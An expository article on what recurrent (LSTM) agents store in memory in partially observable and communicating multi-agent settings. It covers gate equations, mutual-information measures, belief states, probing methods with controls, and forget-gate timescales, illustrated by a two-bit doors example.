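# What recurrent networks keep in memory, and whether the board or their peers' messages drive their decisions

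## Agents that remember a board and hear from their peers

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Earlier inputs can affect later outputs only through this state. In a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, learned gates control what enters the state, what stays there and what passes to the rest of the network. In reinforcement learning, programs called agents observe an environment, such as a map or a game board, choose actions in it and learn from rewards by trial and error. Researchers use LSTMs to control such agents. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its current input and its memory into probabilities over its possible actions. Agents that share an environment can also exchange messages. Each agent's memory then draws on both physical input, which is what it observes of the environment,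 and social input, which is what it receives from other agents, mainly their messages.

In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents on a game that needs both memory and messages. Each agent moves on a five-by-five grid and sees only the three-by-three block around it. The grid holds two items, each with a score, and each agent can read the score of only one. The pair earns a reward if both agents pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment, and a penalty otherwise. At every step, each agent sends its partner one of four symbols, which have no meaning until the agents learn to use them in training. The agents cannot see each other, so they can communicate only through these symbols. Trained pairs succeed in more than 95 per cent of episodes.

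Suppose an agent moves its piece one square left, towards an item. The agent may see the item now, or it may have seen the item two steps earlier and kept a trace of it in the LSTM's state. Or its partner may have sent a symbol marking that item as the better one, and the agent's own view may have had no effect. These causes can also combine. For example, an agent may remember a low score and then receive a symbol that stands for a high one. The move looks the same in each case, so we can't identify its cause from a recording of the game. We have to examine the memory, or change one of the inputs and watch what the agent does.

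### Why an agent needs a memory

An environment is partially observable when the current observation leaves out part of the underlying state. The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a hidden state, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, a reward, and an observation that depends on the state without fully revealing it. Because the current observation, unlike the hidden state, is not enough to predict what comes next, the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed and done so far. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1996) applied techniques from operations research to this model.

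A single screen of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, gave an LSTM agent one screen per step and made the task harder by blanking each screen with probability one half. Individual units of the trained LSTM responded to events that no single screen contains, such as the ball rebounding from a paddle. A network without recurrence got the same information by taking in the last ten screens at once, and the LSTM had no systematic advantage over it in learning to play. Stacking screens works as long as the relevant event appears in the stacked screens.

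In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a version of Battleship in which the board is hidden and the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. To play well, it has to remember where it has already fired. A second version supplies a grid of all past hits and misses, which is what a perfect memory would contain. If agents do better with the grid than without it, memory can improve play, and Tao and colleagues call the environment memory-improvable. They recommend checking for this difference in performance before attributing a higher score to better memory, since network width and other settings also affect scores.

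The T-maze tests whether an agent can remember one fact. A cue at the start of a corridor indicates whether to turn left or right at the far end, and nothing along the corridor repeats it. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) showed that an LSTM agent could learn the task.

Each agent in a group has its own partial view. Kaman (2026) argues in *When to Communicate* that messages are valuable because agents that observe different parts of the world form different belief states (probabilities over the hidden facts), and a message can pass on what one agent has observed and another has not. A peer can therefore supply a fact that the receiver's memory cannot, because the receiver never observed it.

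### The LSTM update

An LSTM passes two vectors from step to step. The cell state c is its internal store, and the hidden state h is a gated version of that store, which the rest of the network reads. At step t the LSTM takes an input vector x_t together with the previous hidden state and computes:

```
i_t = sigmoid(W_i x_t + R_i h_(t-1) + bias_i)    input gate
f_t = sigmoid(W_f x_t + R_f h_(t-1) + bias_f)    forget gate
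o_t = sigmoid(W_o x_t + R_o h_(t-1) + bias_o)    output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + R_g h_(t-1) + bias_g)       candidate value

c_t = f_t * c_(t-1) + i_t * g_t                  cell state
h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)                            hidden state
```

The matrices W weight the current input, the matrices R weight the previous hidden state, and each bias is a constant vector. Training sets all of them. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The asterisk means that two vectors are multiplied entry by entry, so every cell has its own three gates.

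An LSTM can hold information in c that does not currently appear in h. For example, a single cell can store one bit, coded as +1 or −1. When the bit arrives, a forget gate near 0 clears the old content and an input gate near 1 lets in a candidate near +1 or −1. On later steps, a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 preserve the stored value. While the output gate is near 0, h stays near 0 for either bit. Once the output gate opens, h moves to about +0.76 or −0.76, the tanh of the stored value, and the policy can act on the bit.

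The addition in the line for c_t sets the LSTM apart from older recurrent networks, which recompute their whole state at every step from the new input and the old state. In *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) say that this addition lets a stored feature survive many steps without being overwritten and gives the training signal a shorter path back to the step where the feature arrived.

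The original LSTM had no forget gate; later researchers added one so that the network could reset its store. Some versions also connect c directly to the gates through peephole connections, which the equations above leave out. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared a standard version that includes peepholes with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 training runs. No variant improved significantly on the standard version, and the most critical parts were the forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell's output.

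The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative with a single state vector:

```
h_t = (1 - z_t) * h_(t-1) + z_t * n_t
```

Here n_t is a candidate value, and the update gate z_t sets the proportions of old and new, so a GRU cannot add new content without removing the same proportion of the old. The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. A GRU has no output gate and no separate store, so the rest of the network can read everything it holds at every step. Chung and colleagues found both gated designs clearly better than an ungated network on raw speech recordings, but could not rank the LSTM and the GRU.

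A convolutional LSTM is an LSTM whose states and gates are grids with rows and columns. Convolutions replace most of the matrix multiplications, so each location updates from its own neighbourhood. *Convolutional LSTM Network* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced this design to forecast rain from radar maps. On a test with moving handwritten digits, a two-layer version with about 10 million parameters predicted later frames better than an ordinary LSTM with 143 million. Most of the advantage disappeared when Shi and colleagues shrank the neighbourhood in the memory update to a single location, because information could no longer travel across the grid from step to step. For an agent that plays on a board, this layout gives every square its own part of the memory. The network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, discussed below in the tests of whether an agent uses a stored fact,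 has this kind of memory.

LSTMs are old but still strong at some memory tasks. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) chained T-mazes together so that each corridor brought a new cue and made the previous one useless. With corridors of random length and at least three turns, LSTM agents succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of episodes, while no agent built on a transformer or a more structured memory exceeded 43 per cent. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the learned forget gate explains the result. In a further comparison, the LSTM also performed better than a GRU or an ungated network on corridor lengths not seen in training. The transformer's failure is weaker evidence about overwriting, because it did no better than guessing even with a single turn, where there was no old cue to overwrite.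 On a grid where coloured cubes jump to new places and the agent has to keep track of which is where, every design, including the LSTM, scored zero.

### Where messages enter the memory

In the usual communicating agent, messages enter at the same place as observations. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, write the difference between a solitary agent and a communicating one as a single extra term in the LSTM's input:

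```
independent agent:      x_t = e(o_t)
communicating agent:    x_t = e(o_t) + u_t
```

Here o_t is the observation, e is a small learned network that encodes it, and u_t is the aggregated message. In IC3Net, each agent's message is its hidden state. A binary gate multiplies that state by 1 if the agent communicates at that step and by 0 if it stays silent. The receiver gets the average of its peers' gated states, transformed by a learned matrix.

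*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) used a GRU and replaced the plain average with a weighted one. Each sender attaches a signature vector to its message, the receiver computes a query vector from its own state, and a message counts more when its signature matches the query more closely. *Multi-agent Cooperative Games Using Belief Map Assisted Training* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) fed a similar weighted message to an LSTM. In the foraging game, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues looked up a vector for the received symbol, then concatenated its encoding with those of the agent's view and position, instead of summing them, before passing the result to the LSTM. Kaman's agents still use the summed form and change only the rule for when a message goes out.

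Kaman also measured how much communication helps a team. Five agents searched a ten-by-ten grid for a stationary target, each observing only the squares next to it. Teams that used IC3Net got all five agents to the target within 40 steps in 88.6 per cent of episodes. A team without communication, from a single training run, never did. The large gap leaves little doubt that messages help in this game, but it was measured over whole episodes, so any particular step towards the target could still have come from the agent's own view.

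Adding and concatenating differ less than they seem to. Concatenation gives the observation and the message separate blocks of the weights W_i. Addition applies the same weights to both, although the learned matrix applied to the message can turn it in a different direction from the encoded observation. In both designs, each gate's sigmoid receives the sum of contributions from the board, the peers and the old state, plus a constant. Because the sigmoid squeezes this sum, the message's effect on the gate depends on what the board has already contributed. If the board and the message each contribute 2 and everything else contributes nothing, the message alone would raise the gate from 0.50 to 0.88, but on top of the board's contribution it raises the gate only from 0.88 to 0.98.

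The gates then multiply the candidate and the old store, and the matrices R feed the mixture back to every gate at the next step. From the first message onward, the architecture reserves no entry of c or h for either the board or the peers. Training may produce cells that specialise in one or the other, but the equations don't require it. *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (Bhatt and Buro, 2021) treats the hidden state of such an agent as a summary of the observations and messages the agent has received.

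The messages are mixtures too. A peer's hidden state reflects both what that peer observed on its own part of the board and the messages it received earlier. In IC3Net, those messages can include the receiver's own hidden state, which returns to it two steps later inside a peer's message. Social input can therefore carry physical facts, including some that the receiver observed itself.

### Two bits and two doors

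The rest of the discussion uses a small example that keeps these strands apart. A receiver with an LSTM observes a bit b on its board at the first step. At the second step, the board is blank and a bit m arrives from a peer. After several empty steps, the receiver has to choose between door 0 and door 1, and it earns a reward if it picks the right one. The task is a T-maze with a second cue, which comes from another agent.

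In the *combining* version, b and m are independent coin flips, and the right door is b XOR m, which is door 1 if the bits differ and door 0 if they match. In the *duplicate* version, m is a copy of b, so either bit alone is enough to identify the right door.

| b (board) | m (peer) | Right door, combining | Right door, duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | never occurs |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | never occurs |
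| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the combining version, an agent that knows only b or only m guesses right half the time, because neither bit alone carries any information about the door, but the two together determine it. In the duplicate version, either bit is enough to determine the door, so the other adds nothing. Adding up the information each bit carries alone therefore gives zero bits in the combining version and two in the duplicate version, although the choice between the doors is worth exactly one bit in both. Any method that divides a decision between board and peer has to handle both cases.

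*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out the least that a recurrent memory can carry and still reproduce a given behaviour. A distinction has to stay in memory only if some later action depends on it and no later observation will restore it in time. In one example, a robot sees two binary cues, waits, grasps an object on the side that one cue indicated and places it in the slot that the other indicated. It needs two bits of memory while it waits, even though its behaviour during the wait depends on neither cue. It needs one bit after the grasp and none after the placement.

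By the same rule, the combining version of the doors task requires the receiver to remember one bit, b, between the first and second steps. The duplicate version requires no memory then, because m will supply the same information, so an agent that ignored its board entirely would still choose correctly every time. After the second step, both versions require one bit. In the combining version, the receiver can store only whether b and m differed and discard b and m themselves.

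A trained network may store more than it needs, since the reward does not penalise surplus memory. One way it can solve the combining version is with its gates. If each bit is again coded as +1 or −1, and h encodes the board bit b when the message arrives, one cell can open its input gate only when b is 1 and store the message bit with its sign reversed. Another cell can open only when b is 0 and store the message bit unchanged. The sum of the two cells is then positive exactly when the bits differ. The message supplies the number stored and the board determines which cell stores it, so the network holds both original bits throughout the wait. A different network could store only the answer, in a single cell, and behave identically at the doors.

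Five questions about such a network therefore need separate answers. The first is what the state *holds* at a given step, meaning which facts someone could recover from c and h, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers. Measuring only part of the state can miss some of these facts. Li and colleagues found only 1.06 of the required two bits in a compressed readout of a GRU on the robot task, because the part of the state they had not measured carried the rest. The second question is how the network *keeps* a fact, for example whether a forget gate stays near 1 through the wait. The third is how training *produces* that mechanism, since a network may have room for a fact and never learn to retain it. In 32 runs on standard memory tasks with a delay of 100 steps, Li and colleagues required a recurrent policy to carry two or three bits, and none of the runs met their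 criterion.

A choice can be *owed to* two inputs, the board and the peer, and we ask how much of the decision for door 1 is due to each. To test whether the network *uses* one of its own stored values, we change that value and see whether the choice changes. In the duplicate version, an agent can keep m intact until the end and still pick the door from b alone.

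## What it means for a memory to hold a fact

Saying that the receiver's LSTM in the doors example holds the board bit b can mean three things. A fact is *decodable* if someone who sees only the state, c and h, can recover it better than by guessing. A fact is *remembered* if the state contains information about it that the agent's present input does not. The state as a whole is *sufficient* if it contains everything from the agent's history that the agent needs to make the best choices now and later.

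In the combining version, b is on the board at the first step, so almost any network's state will reflect it. Being able to decode b at that step doesn't show that the network remembers it. At the second step the board is blank, so if b can still be decoded from the state, the network must have carried it over. Once the peer's bit m has arrived, a state that contains only b is no longer enough.

### Information in bits

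The entropy of a variable, written H, measures uncertainty about it. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit and a known fact has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

```
I(X ; Y) = H(X) - H(X | Y)
```

H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The table gives the mutual information between each fact and the state, for three memories the receiver might have during the wait.

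| What the memory stores | Bits about b | Bits about m | Bits about the right door | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| b and m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| only whether b and m differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

So a memory can hold b perfectly and still be useless for choosing a door. It can also be enough to choose the right door every time while containing no information about either bit alone.

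Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure of what an agent remembers, as opposed to what it currently senses. With E for the environment, M for the memory and S for the present sensor readings, they define

```
R = I(E ; M | S) = I(E ; M) - I(E ; M ; S)
```

R is the information the memory carries about the environment for someone who already knows the sensor readings. A digital camera has an R of zero because the sensor readings completely determine its stored picture, even though that picture matches the scene. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) describes R as what a brain knows about its world "with its eyes closed". In the doors example, R for b is zero while b is on the board and one bit during the wait if the network has kept b.

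The last term in the formula, the information that all three variables share, can be negative. Suppose that while m is still arriving, the state stores only whether b and m differ. The state alone gives no information about b, but the state and m together determine it. I(E ; M) is then 0, the shared term is −1, and R is one bit. So a fact can count as remembered even if it can't be decoded from the state alone.

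Marstaller and colleagues applied R to a simulated agent that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Its four sensors had a gap in the middle, so most readings could come from a block of either size, and the agent had to compare readings from at least two moments. They evolved the agent's network by mutation and selection over 10,000 generations, rather than training it with gradients. They did 200 runs with neural networks and 200 with "Markov brains", which are networks of logic gates. R rose in both designs. Runs with a higher R also performed better among the Markov brains (a rank correlation of 0.55), but the relation was not significant among the neural networks. In both designs, the memory carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about the present, which fits a task that requires a comparison over time.

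Estimating these quantities gets harder as the state grows. Marstaller and colleagues converted every continuous unit to 0 or 1, splitting its range at zero, so a unit that coded a bit as 0.2 or 0.8 would have appeared empty because both values become 1. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compress groups of hidden states into a limited set of discrete codes and count how often the codes occur together. The number of codes caps the result, so they interpret only comparisons between measurements, not absolute values.

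### The belief state as a benchmark

To test whether a state is sufficient, researchers compare it with the belief state, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would give to each possible hidden situation after everything observed so far. Bayes' rule updates it at every step:

```
new belief(s') = k * P(observation | s', action) * sum over s of [ P(s' | s, action) * old belief(s) ]
```

The constant k makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent with the belief state can discard its history without losing anything that matters for its choices.

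In the standard Tiger test, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the treasure gives a reward of 10, the tiger gives a penalty of 100, and the agent can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1. If listening gives the correct side 80 per cent of the time, then after one sound from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.80, and opening the right-hand door would lose 12 on average. After a second sound from the left, the belief is 0.94, and opening the same door would gain about 3.5. The second sound changes the value of acting on the best guess but not the guess itself, so a memory that stored only the guess would not be enough to decide when to open a door.

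Each new belief depends only on the old belief and the latest action and observation, and *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* points out that a recurrent network's update has the same form. In Tiger, every sound from the left adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and every sound from the right subtracts it. A single LSTM cell whose forget gate stays at 1 could keep this running sum. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when the hidden situation changes deterministically, which includes a tiger that stays where it is, a linear recurrent memory can reproduce the belief exactly, in logarithmic form.

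A belief state can contain more than the agent needs. In the combining version, the full belief after the message arrives identifies both b and m, which takes two bits, but choosing a door requires only one. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a recurrent policy only has to represent the part of the belief that the optimal action depends on. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) found that as training went on, hidden states shared more information with beliefs about variables that mattered for control and less with beliefs about other variables.

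A memory can also drop too much. Before the message arrives, the probability that door 1 is correct is one half, whatever the value of b. A memory that kept only this probability would have nothing to combine with m. The belief has to cover the bits themselves until the network can compute the answer.

### From single cells to probes

Early studies looked for facts in individual cells. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell started high on each new line and fell with every character, so it tracked the position in the line. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100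 characters. The LSTM also predicted the novel's line breaks, which come about every 70 characters, distinctly better than a model that used only the last 20 characters, as expected if it kept track of its position in the line.

This method finds a fact only if one cell tracks it and someone recognises the pattern. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, tried it on a GRU with only 15 units and could not draw definite conclusions. They turned to what they called diagnostic classifiers, which are now usually called probes. A linear probe for a binary fact works as follows:

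1. Freeze the trained network, run it on many episodes, and record the state s at the chosen step together with the true value of the fact.
2. Set some episodes aside for testing. Keep all steps of an episode together, because neighbouring states are often nearly identical.
3. On the remaining episodes, fit one weight per unit and a constant, so that sigmoid(w · s + constant) predicts the probability that the fact is true.
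4. Measure the accuracy on the test episodes and compare it with guessing.

Reading a single cell is equivalent to using a probe that gives every other unit a weight of zero. A probe's accuracy also sets a minimum for the mutual information between the state and the fact. If a probe recovers a fair coin flip 90 per cent of the time, the state carries at least 0.53 bits about it, and possibly more that the probe missed.

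Hupkes and colleagues trained a GRU to read arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time and output the answer, then compared two ways it might do this. After reading the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), a network that solves the inner brackets first should hold −1, while one that keeps a running total should hold 6. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, predictions from linear probes correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket results. Both probes were linear and read the same states, so the power of the probe alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The match with the running total was only approximate. The running-total probe's output changed smoothly where the true total jumps, and it fitted poorly when the brackets nested to the right.

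### Does a successful probe show that the network stores the fact?

The usual argument runs:

1. A probe predicts the fact from the network's state on new examples.
2. The probe reads the fact from the state and does not work it out from other contents.
3. The probe reads this fact and not another one that tends to accompany it.
4. Therefore the network stores the fact.

Test episodes establish the opening premise, but the next two need evidence of their own.

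**The probe may compute the fact itself.** A probe cannot recover information that is missing from the state, but it can combine pieces that the network has left separate. If one cell stores b and another stores m, a probe with a hidden layer can learn to output b XOR m, even if the network never computes it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the state preserves its input completely, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. In that case, being able to decode a fact is no evidence that the network has singled it out.

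Their remedy is a control task. They probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, for parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word a random tag, the same one at every occurrence, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. Although the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, the second probe's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe was much better at memorising tags. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity.

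*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is an unnatural task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but under the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the states. A probe that needs a complicated rule or a lot of data then scores worse, even if it ends up accurate.

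Two simpler baselines suit agents. The first is the same probe trained on the agent's current observation and message. If it does as well as the probe trained on the recurrent state, the state probe gives no evidence of memory. This is a practical version of the idea behind R. The second is a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network, because even random recurrent weights leave traces of recent inputs in the state. Kuo and colleagues found that a small neural network, used as a probe, could closely recover belief states from untrained recurrent layers on a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Success with a probe that powerful is therefore no evidence that the agent has learned to track beliefs.

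A weaker check is to shuffle the labels. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) refits its belief probe after pairing the states with the wrong beliefs, to see whether the probe could fit arbitrary labels. This guards against chance fits, but it can't detect a probe that computes the fact from other stored information, because shuffling also breaks the link between that information and the labels.

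**The probe may read a different fact.** Suppose that in the duplicate version, where m always equals b, the network stores b and ignores the message. A probe trained to find m would still be right every time, and it would also pass a control task with random labels. High selectivity therefore can't show which of two properties the network stores when they always occur together, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. To tell the two apart, we need episodes in which they differ.

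Time and place often cause this problem. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), linear probes recovered foraging agents' positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future from their recurrent states, which the paper interprets as memory and planning. However, an agent that moves gradually is usually still near its recent positions, so these probes should be compared with one that receives only the current position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes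 scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes on an LSTM agent need the same precaution if its state reveals how many steps have passed.

Beliefs are also closely correlated with the hidden state itself. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text in which a hidden variable moved among eight states, and a linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs. But for a control model that had seen the eight states just as often, the probe's R² (the share of variation it explains) was only about 0.08 lower. After enough text from one state, the ideal observer is almost certain of that state, so a model that only recognises the current state looks as if it were tracking beliefs. The paper attributes only the remaining 0.08 to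 knowledge of how one state constrains the next.

**A failed probe does not show absence.** Hupkes and colleagues took low accuracy as a sign that the hidden state does not represent the information. The two-cell solution to the combining version, in which b determines which cell stores the message, is a counterexample. If cell 1 is the one that reverses the message's sign and the network keeps nothing else, the four cases look like this:

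| b | m | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Sum (right door) | Difference, cell 2 − cell 1 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe can read the right door from the sum of the two cells and m from their difference, but no weighting of the cells separates b = 0 from b = 1. Standard fitting would give both cells a weight of zero, and the probe would do no better than guessing. The cells still hold b in full, because b determines which one is non-zero, and a probe that can use absolute values can read it.

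Probes can also miss a fact because they read only part of the state. For example, a probe that reads only h can miss what c holds while the output gate is closed. A researcher should therefore probe both vectors and try more flexible probes, with controls, before concluding that a fact is absent. Sometimes behaviour shows that the memory held a fact even if the probes missed it. An agent that always picks the right door in the combining version must have carried b from the first step to the second.

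Even if a probe passes every control, it does not show that the network uses the fact. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes found features that a model did not use for its task.

### Recurrent networks compared with belief states

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) ran this test in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, ungated recurrent networks and transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by small random processes. One process had three hidden states, and an ideal observer's beliefs formed a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A single linear map with a constant term, applied to the LSTM's activations, reproduced the pattern. The map also preserved the similarities between pairs of beliefs, with an R² of at least 0.99.

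Two of their comparisons answer objections raised above. Untrained networks gave poor fits under the same map, so training had produced the structure. The activations also fitted the true beliefs better than they fitted the beliefs of an observer who uses only the last three symbols, so a summary of recent input does not explain the result. For two other processes, which cannot be described with finitely many ordinary hidden states, the activations matched compact descriptions that use the mathematics of quantum theory and its generalisations.

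Those networks learned to predict, and good prediction requires the whole belief about what comes next. Agents that learn from reward need only what affects their choices. Kuo and colleagues studied such agents on Tiger, slot-machine tasks and others. They mapped each agent's state to the ideal belief to test whether the state contained that belief, then mapped the belief back to the state to test whether the state contained anything else. In most tasks the agents earned close to the best possible reward, but the mapping from beliefs back to their recurrent layers remained poor. Their memories therefore contained distinctions that an ideal reasoner would drop. For instance, if the tiger stays put, a sound from the left followed by one from the right leaves the same belief as the opposite order, but the recurrent state may differ.

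These results are compatible because a linear map can extract a belief from the state and ignore the rest, so a memory can be sufficient and still hold unnecessary information. When Kuo and colleagues also trained agents to predict upcoming observations and rewards, a narrow layer after the recurrent one came much closer to the ideal belief, but the recurrent layer kept the unnecessary information.

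### Storage in one cell or across many

Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, asked how such information is distributed. They returned to the block-catching task with LSTMs, ungated recurrent networks and Markov brains, each with ten hidden units or their equivalent. They evolved 400 populations of each and analysed only the agents that made no mistakes, which came from 64 LSTM populations, 130 ungated populations and 154 Markov-brain populations.

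For every unit, they computed R separately for the block's size, its direction and its side relative to the agent. They then measured overlap in two ways. Overlap within units takes the smaller of the R values for two facts in the same unit. Overlap across units takes the smaller of the R values for one fact in two different units. Each measure is the sum of these smaller values over all such pairs.

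In the two-cell solution, each cell alone reveals b completely, because it is zero for one value of b and non-zero for the other. Each cell reveals m only when it is non-zero, which is half the time, so it carries half a bit about m. The overlap within cells is 0.5 bits in each cell, or 1 bit in total. The overlap across cells is 1 bit for b and 0.5 bits for m, or 1.5 bits in total. A network with one cell for b and another for m would score zero on both measures.

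The Markov brains had the least overlap on both measures, the ungated networks had the most, and the LSTMs were in between. Some LSTM units specialised in a particular fact, while others held a mixture of facts. Hintze and colleagues suggest that wiring explains the difference. Evolution can connect the parts of a Markov brain freely, while in an LSTM nearly everything connects to everything else.

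They also replaced sensor readings with random ones at varying rates. The Markov brains tolerated this noise best and the ungated networks worst, and Hintze and colleagues conclude that spread-out storage makes a network fragile. The evidence for that cause is thin, because their trend line runs through the averages of only three designs, which also differ in their wiring and in whether their units take binary or continuous values. They also evolved their LSTMs, so storage may be more or less spread out in agents trained by gradient descent. Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs with gradient descent and found some cells that each tracked a single recognisable fact.

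Measuring one unit at a time can also miss facts entirely. Marstaller and colleagues note that a pair of units can carry more information about a feature than the two carry separately. This would be true of a cell for b and a cell for m when the feature is the right door.

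## How the network keeps a fact over time

Suppose one cell of the receiver's LSTM stores the board bit b as +1 or −1 at the first step of the doors example. If the input gate then stays closed, nothing new enters the cell, and each step only multiplies the old content by the forget gate. With a constant forget gate f, a fraction f^n of the stored value remains after n steps.

| Forget gate | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Steps until half is left | Input the sigmoid needs |
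|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 | 6.9 |

Nearly identical gates can therefore differ greatly in how long they preserve a value. The last column shows what the weights and the bias must add up to. For gates near 1, raising that sum by 2.3 makes the memory last about ten times longer. Cells in the same network can have very different gates. For example, the Sokoban network discussed below has both short-term and long-term channels.

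*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) describes each cell by its forgetting time, −1/ln f, where f is the value of the forget gate. After that time, 37 per cent of a stored value remains. For a gate of 0.95, the forgetting time is 19.5 steps. When the gate varies, the paper estimates the forgetting time from the gate's average value, which can overstate how long the cell keeps a value. For example, a gate that is 1 for nine steps and 0 for one step averages 0.9. A constant gate of 0.9 would preserve 35 per cent of a stored value over ten steps, but the single zero erases it completely.

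Researchers can also shorten the memory on purpose. *Memory Time Span in LSTMs for Multi-Speaker Source Separation* (2018) multiplies every forget gate by a constant a below 1, so even a fully open gate preserves at most a^n of the old content after n steps. When a is 0.95, the first row of the table shows the most the forget gate can preserve.

A probe or a later layer can scale a shrunken value back up, so shrinkage alone does not necessarily lose it. The greater danger is that other input to the cell corrupts the value. Suppose the forget gate is 0.95, the input gate is slightly open at 0.01, and the candidate value is 1 at every step. The cell drifts towards 0.2. A stored −1 turns positive at the 35th step, and a policy that reads the cell's sign gets the wrong bit.

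### When a message enters the same cell

At the second step, the peer's bit m arrives and may enter the cell that holds b. With both bits coded as +1 or −1, the cell's new content is f times b plus the input gate times m.

| Forget gate, input gate | b=0, m=0 | b=0, m=1 | b=1, m=0 | b=1, m=1 | Bits left about b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 1 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 1 |
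| 0.95, 0.5 | −1.45 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.45 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the message replaces the board fact. In the second row, all four values differ, so the cell still holds b, but its sign follows the message. A policy that reads only the sign would act on the peer's bit. In the third row, the sign still follows the board. In the last row, the cell loses half the information about b, because a value of 0 shows only that the bits differ, which is the answer in the combining version of the task.

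A message can also erase a fact without writing anything, because messages reach the forget gate as well as the candidate. If the rest of the input contributes 3 to the forget gate and the message contributes −6, the gate drops from 0.95 to 0.05. One step at 0.05 removes more of b than 50 steps at 0.95.
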